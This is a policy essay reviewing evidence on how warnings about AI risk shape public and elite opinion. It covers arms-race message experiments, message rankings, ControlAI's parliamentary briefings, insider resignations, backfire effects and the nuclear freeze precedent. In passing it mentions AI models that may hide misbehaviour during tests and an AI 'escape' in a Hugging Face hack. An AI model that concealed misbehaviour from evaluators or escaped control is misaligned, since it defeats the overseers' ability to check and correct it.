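Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a test of messages about an arms race in 2019. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans for their survey and selected 2,000 of them to match the population. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, some of these people read one of three short news articles:

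- A senior security official says the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warns that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gives a similar warning and urges people to use AI for the good of everyone.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

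Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure apparently refers to average agreement on a scale, not the share of people who changed sides. No article increased support for cooperation. Three articles and two policies made six comparisons, and even if the articles had no effect, at least one comparison would appear statistically significant by chance about a quarter of the time. It's also hard to see why Musk's warning worked when Hawking's didn't. The result needs repeating, especially since Americans' opinions of both Musk and China may have changed since the experiment.

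The appeal to stay ahead of China had no clear effect either. But Zhang and Dafoe told all participants, including the comparison group, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so their experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects opinion.

Many participants didn't see the two policies as alternatives, and participants' views of one barely predicted their views of the other. People who had read the Musk article were more likely to think the country had to choose between them. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race should explain how military investment makes cooperation harder. This may still be good advice, since most people in the CBS poll of September 2026 wanted both to slow AI down and to develop it faster than China.

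In another part of the survey, the researchers asked some people to rate American AI research and others to rate China's. 46% called America's above average or the best in the world, while 52% said this of China's. The researchers recommended testing how accurate information about the two countries would change opinion. An American who learns that her country is ahead might feel that it can slow down, or she might want it to keep moving fast to protect its lead.

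No published experiment seems to have measured whether people still support slowing down when a rival doesn't, though this would be the most useful test for the argument about racing. Pollsters have asked about the trade-off directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from Change Research, reports that a majority chose stricter rules in April 2026. But such a poll can't show how many people would change their minds if they learned that China was going ahead. An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of China leading in AI could weaken support for restrictions, though only a minority wanted rapid development.

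A researcher could test this by telling one random group that China had agreed to slow down, telling another that it had refused, and asking both whether the United States should slow down. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, she would need about 1,600 people in each group. She would also have to choose the answer options carefully, because support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. In a June 2026 poll described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred a ban to mandatory safety standards.

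Researchers have registered broader experiments on AI and policy. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (Betai and Chen, 2025) compares six short lessons about generative AI with a control and measures support for national and global rules. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* has a planned sample of 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. An experiment with groups that small could miss a change of several points.

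### Jobs, children or extinction

To learn which warning would make people act, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction ranked lower, and those about extinction came last.

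Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. For example, a parent can imagine a chatbot harming her child more easily than she can imagine a superintelligence.

This method ranks messages reliably, but it doesn't measure whether any of them persuades people or gets them to act, for example by signing a petition. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who worries about her job might therefore want help with training and have no opinion on how fast anyone should build AGI.

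Campaigners may not have to choose one theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people used dials to record their reactions as they heard messages about AI. The company recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face hack, and only then discussing catastrophe. It says this story appealed to conservative and liberal men and women alike. Hearing about a real escape may make later dangers easier to imagine, but the focus groups can't establish that, because dials only record what people like while they are listening. Testing the effect of the order would require presenting the same material to other people in a different order.

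### Talk of inevitability

Politicians who want to regulate AI may weaken their own case by how they describe it, according to the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues. In an opinion piece in The Contrarian, published shortly after Anthropic's share sale, the institute said people commonly expect AI to bring either progress towards utopia or an unavoidable apocalypse. Either way, they think nobody can change AI's course, so they see little reason to demand rules. One of its examples is a senator who compared the Senate to a glacier and AI's risks to a rushing stream.

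The institute advises speakers to explain that people design and operate AI products, that these people and their data have biases, and that lawmakers can regulate the industry as they regulate others. It also discourages describing AI agents as characters with motives, because listeners may then think about punishing the agent and forget the company that made it.

FrameWorks says its advice is based on research into how Americans think about AI, which it began in 2022. The article doesn't give a sample size, describe an experiment or report how much any message changed support for regulation, so its claim about inevitability is plausible but unproven. The Future of Life Institute's survey is also evidence against a simple version of that claim, since the best-informed respondents tended both to expect expert-level AI and to want strict conditions on it. They may have thought that AI was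 coming but that governments could still influence how it arrived.

An experiment could separate the effect of believing that powerful AI is likely from the effect of believing that nobody can stop it. One group would read that powerful AI is likely, a second that it is likely and nobody can stop it, and a third that it is likely and governments can control it. If FrameWorks is right, the second group should be the least interested in regulation.

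### How long corrections last, and what people do with them

The Harvard audience took its second survey the same evening, and the Observatory's participants took theirs right after the article or video. The Observatory didn't measure how long the effects lasted, though it cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists.

Studies of other subjects suggest that some of the effect of correcting a belief lasts. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, in *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), found that opinion articles still influenced readers' views on policy a month later. Porter and Wood, in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), tested corrections of false claims in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and could still detect most of the effects after more than two weeks. An election campaign lasts much longer than either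 of these periods, and people will hear other messages about AI in the meantime.

People can also keep a corrected belief without changing their vote. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed Americans corrections of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him no less. People often choose a candidate for many reasons, so losing one makes little difference. Suppose a video about AI persuades 60 of every 1,000 voters, 30 of them still agree on election day, and one in ten of those 30 lets it decide their vote. The video would then change three votes in 1,000, which would matter only in a very close race.

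Correcting a belief about other people can have a larger effect on what someone does. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott report an experiment with young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did too. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were more likely than the other wives to have applied for a job outside the home.

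The Saudi men already approved of the change and had been wrong about their neighbours' views. A developer that would like to slow down but assumes its rivals wouldn't may be in a similar position. Telling it what its rivals really want could achieve more than another warning about extinction. But the Saudi men had no strong reason to lie to the researchers, whereas an AI company or a government might falsely claim to want a slowdown so that it could get ahead.

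### Investors and policymakers

The AI studies described above recruited members of the public or, in one case, AI experts. None recruited investors or policymakers, so they can't show whether correcting a belief about AGI would change an investment or a law. Coppock and colleagues did test their articles on an elite group that included journalists, academics and congressional staff, and found that its members were about as easy to persuade as everyone else. If that holds for AI, public experiments may be a reasonable guide to what officials will believe, though not to what they will do.

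Butler and Nickerson, in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), sent a randomly chosen half of the members of New Mexico's lower house a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal. Those who received it were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Researchers could repeat this experiment with a bill on AI testing, since most Americans say they want stricter rules and some legislators may not know it.

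Such a test would be harder to run on investors. A fund manager can tell a researcher that she no longer believes in the AGI windfall and still keep all her shares, so the researcher would need to see her later trades.

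## What information campaigns have done, and how they can backfire

Since 2023, campaigners have published open statements, made films, briefed legislators and quit AI companies in protest. The effects of these campaigns are hard to judge because the people who heard them weren't chosen at random. Most campaigns have published figures only for their reach, and a campaign may reach millions of people without changing what they believe or do.

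### Open statements

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the 2023 statement on extinction. It is a single sentence and calls for no specific action, which probably made it easier for the heads of the leading developers to sign. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September, and campaigners cite it to politicians who might otherwise dismiss extinction as science fiction.

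In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

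Most Americans seem to have agreed with the second statement before it was published. In a survey that ended over two weeks earlier, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). A list of signatories can still show a nervous politician that she wouldn't be alone. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed bans by September 2026, but that summer's hacks had given them a more obvious reason than the statement.

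### Books, films and videos

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller in 2025, and *The AI Doc*, a documentary about hopes and fears for AI, opened in American cinemas in 2026. Sales figures don't show what readers and viewers believed afterwards.

Video channels are easier to compare, because YouTube publishes how often people watch each video. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated what channels about AI risk achieve for each dollar they spend. They calculated

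views × length × share watched × A × F × M

and divided the result by the cost. Here A is the importance of the audience, F is how well the video conveys its message, and M is how far the person doing the evaluation agrees with that message. Good channels came out at 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. By comparison, a dollar spent on YouTube adverts buys about 8 minutes of viewing.

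That comparison overstates the channels' advantage, because the advertising minutes are unadjusted. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, drew about 32 million minutes of viewing for an estimated $1 million. That is 32 minutes per dollar, four times as many as an advert gets. Counting each of his viewers as 12 average people raises the figure to about 380. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly because everyone he asked thought of Miles first, and three of them said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

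The data are also shaky. One creator calculated that his short videos had earned 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, while Abramovitch and Chen had listed 18. Abramovitch defended his cost estimate, which included the creator's unpaid time. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes the more basic objection that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. The three people who changed careers are better evidence of success than the 32 million minutes, though the number is small and they might have found the field anyway.

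### Briefings for legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, tries to persuade politicians in person. It began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing contacts. It tells them that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asks them to sign a public statement supporting binding rules for the most powerful AI. The group reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that it had more than 110 supporters by January 2026, and that about half of the British legislators it briefed went on to support the campaign.

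*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares the campaign with eight others and is the closest thing to an outside check on it. The two writers counted 125 signatories by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and attributed the work to about three full-time staff. They called it one of the fastest British campaigns they had found. But they disclosed that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, took some of their data from its staff and let it comment on their draft.

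ControlAI's campaign looks slower if one counts only members of the House of Commons (MPs). About 46 of the 125 politicians were MPs, or roughly three for each month of the campaign. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, more than seven a month. However, the People's Pledge had a popular cause and a sympathetic press, while few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started.

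Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who don't reply, so ControlAI shouldn't expect to persuade half of Parliament. Still, a politician who signs a public statement risks more than a voter who answers a poll. Meetings worked much better than mass emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but lgonza and their co-author credit those emails with only five to ten signatures.

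Some supporters have done more than sign. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government refused, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get far without the government's support.

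On 30 November Burnham came closer to the campaigners' position. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point and that humans must always keep control of it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He promised to seek an international agreement, as the September letter had asked, while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. But he proposed transparency and independent checks instead of a ban.

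ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over, so it may have helped persuade him. Burnham himself cited the government's AI Security Institute and his conversations with the heads of AI companies. He also said attackers had used AI in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Any of these could have persuaded him without a campaign.

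### Insiders who speak out

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached far more people than the briefings did. His post announcing it drew over 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Other researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings, including Jan Leike in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma in February 2026, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. This time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

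One of them, Evan Hubinger, works on safety. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet to ensure that an AI more capable than people would obey them (The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*).

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. But Quinnipiac's polls from March and September show that general opinion of AI hardly moved.

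Miotti says Coxon's warning alerted lawmakers around the world, but it can't have prompted Sobel's bill, which was introduced on the day Coxon resigned. It might have encouraged Dario Amodei to publish his call for a slower pace four days later, though Amodei had already supported the employees' letter in July. Coxon feared that Anthropic would have to compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he told Axios that he hadn't seen it do so. His resignation is therefore weak evidence about how the company had behaved.

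Insiders have had a clearer effect, though on a narrower problem. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped the restriction and released most former employees from it. OpenAI could do this quickly and cheaply, whereas it loses customers when it delays a model.

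Former employees also told a House of Commons committee that commercial pressure and restrictive contracts can discourage staff from raising concerns. In November 2026 the committee called for a regulator that could pause risky training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If Parliament creates that regulator, these former employees will have helped produce a law that can slow developers down.

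### When people hear half a warning

A warning about AI can also make people want to build it faster. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, explained how in a 2023 essay. Suppose you tell a friend that AI could soon be immensely powerful and that building it in a hurry would be dangerous. You have to convince her of the power first, because she won't worry about a weak machine. But the power is also easier to understand than the danger, so she may accept only that part and decide that people she trusts should build AI first.

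Karnofsky distinguishes the competition frame, in which what matters is who builds AI, from the caution frame, in which everyone may lose if anyone hurries. He considers it risky to tell people only that powerful AI is coming, or only that AI is dangerous, without explaining how. People with a vague idea of the danger may think it has passed once AI models seem to stop misbehaving, although the models may only have learned to hide their misbehavior.

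Karnofsky would rather people heard that AI could harm whoever builds it, that good behaviour in tests can be misleading, and that developers should show a system is safe before they release it. He also prefers repeated conversations to viral posts, which favours ControlAI's method over Coxon's. He says he has seen half-understood warnings backfire several times but gives no examples, and nobody seems to have tested his theory in an experiment.

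The founding of OpenAI is the best-documented case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard, the danger that a warning about a powerful technology draws people into building it. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015, Sam Altman praised the book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

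In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. That December, the two men and several others announced OpenAI. Altman later said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for years, had been critical in the decision to start it.

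Karnofsky's theory explains only part of this, because Altman had apparently heard the whole warning. He accepted that AI was dangerous but didn't believe people could refuse to build it, and he thought it would be safer if some people built it rather than others. Coxon says Anthropic's staff now reason the same way. According to The Straits Times, he thinks they are racing because they "believe no one else will act responsibly".

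The documents don't prove that fear was the main motive. Altman was writing to a rich man known to fear AI, and in the same email he proposed start-up-style pay for the staff if the project succeeded. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so a contest over AGI might have begun without OpenAI, though perhaps later.

### Rivalry and fatalism

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, shows how a warning can encourage national rivalry. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that superintelligence was a matter of national security, and that America must lead and must not mishandle the technology. The essay has a long section on alignment, but an official could easily remember only the argument that America must lead.

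Five months later the congressional commission on China proposed its "Manhattan Project-like program". The timing suggests the essay had some influence, but Altman had been warning American officials about a Chinese project of that kind since 2017. Aschenbrenner probably made an existing idea more popular and urgent.

ControlAI takes a similar risk by calling superintelligence a threat to national security. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's British campaign, complained that Britain was being left behind in AI. She said success would mean serious investment in British AI as well as recognition of the threat from superintelligence. A minister could agree to the investment and ignore the threat. Miotti tries to prevent this by saying that superintelligence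 would endanger every country, whoever built it.

People who think disaster is certain may also give up. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that his institute's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He meant that people should keep improving the odds even if they expected to lose. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied within days that this phrasing could discourage people, and urged them to look for ways they could still win. The exchange shows that people in the field worried about fatalism, but not how many readers gave up.

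Altman's email is better evidence, because his belief that nobody could stop AI led him to build it rather than do nothing. FrameWorks' warning about talk of inevitability may therefore matter even more for engineers than for voters. Campaigners can reduce the danger of fatalism by naming something people can do, as Coxon did when he suggested a temporary pause in making models more capable.

### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

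The American nuclear freeze movement is a much better documented precedent. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That year voters supported a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

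On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. Researchers at George Washington University surveyed people before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions. Many Americans already supported a nuclear freeze, and most already knew that nuclear war would be terrible.

President Reagan had seen the film in October and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

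In 1984 Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. But that January he had also begun to speak more warmly of negotiating with Moscow, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about why:

- Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives much of the credit to protesters in America and Europe, who made it costly for governments not to negotiate.
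- Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), emphasises Reagan's own fear of an accidental war, which grew after a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders in November 1983. She thinks the film contributed to that fear.
- Others credit Gorbachev, Reagan's long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, or the American military build-up.

The freeze movement may also have backfired. In March 1983 Reagan announced a programme to defend the country against missiles, later nicknamed "Star Wars". Frances FitzGerald, in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), presents the programme partly as an answer to the movement. If she is right, public fear of nuclear weapons helped prompt another expensive military programme.

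*The Day After* seems to have changed few ordinary viewers' opinions, but it may have affected President Reagan, who could negotiate with Moscow. No single person has comparable power to slow AI development, because several companies and at least two governments would have to agree.

### Matching messages to beliefs

Campaigners can judge their results better if they decide in advance whose belief they want to change and what that person should then do differently. The table lists both for beliefs that critics call misconceptions, though some of these are disputed forecasts.

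| Belief | Who is said to hold it | Message that would answer it | Likely misreading | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write an AI model's behaviour line by line (false) | The public | Developers train models and can't fully predict what they will do | Nobody is responsible for what AI does | More people answer correctly a month later |
| Whoever builds AGI first will control it (disputed) | Company leaders, officials | The winner could lose control of its own system | AGI is so powerful that we must get it first | Developers accept a pause that binds their rivals too |
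| AGI is imminent (disputed) | Investors, officials | Name the ability you expect, the date and the evidence | AI has stopped improving | Laws and contracts refer to abilities that people can test |
| China's government is racing to AGI (unproven) | US officials | China competes in AI but hasn't openly committed itself to reaching AGI first | China is weak, so we should extend our lead | Briefed legislators support safety tests more often than others |
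| The first company to AGI will capture most of its value (disputed) | Some investors | Rivals catch up within months and prices fall | Leads are short, so release models faster | Investors accept delays without demanding cheaper shares |
| Rivals would never slow down (disputed) | Developers, governments | Here is what your rivals would accept, and how you could check | They are bluffing, or losing | Rivals sign an agreement and inspectors confirm that they keep it |
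| Nobody can stop AI (disputed) | Voters, AI company staff | OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work before, and governments can require it | The companies have everything under control | More people contact legislators, or refuse to do risky work |
| AI is too dangerous to develop quickly (disputed) | Voters, according to supporters of speed | Delay could cost lives, and some past fears were exaggerated | All warnings about AI are false | People accept useful products and still support safety tests |
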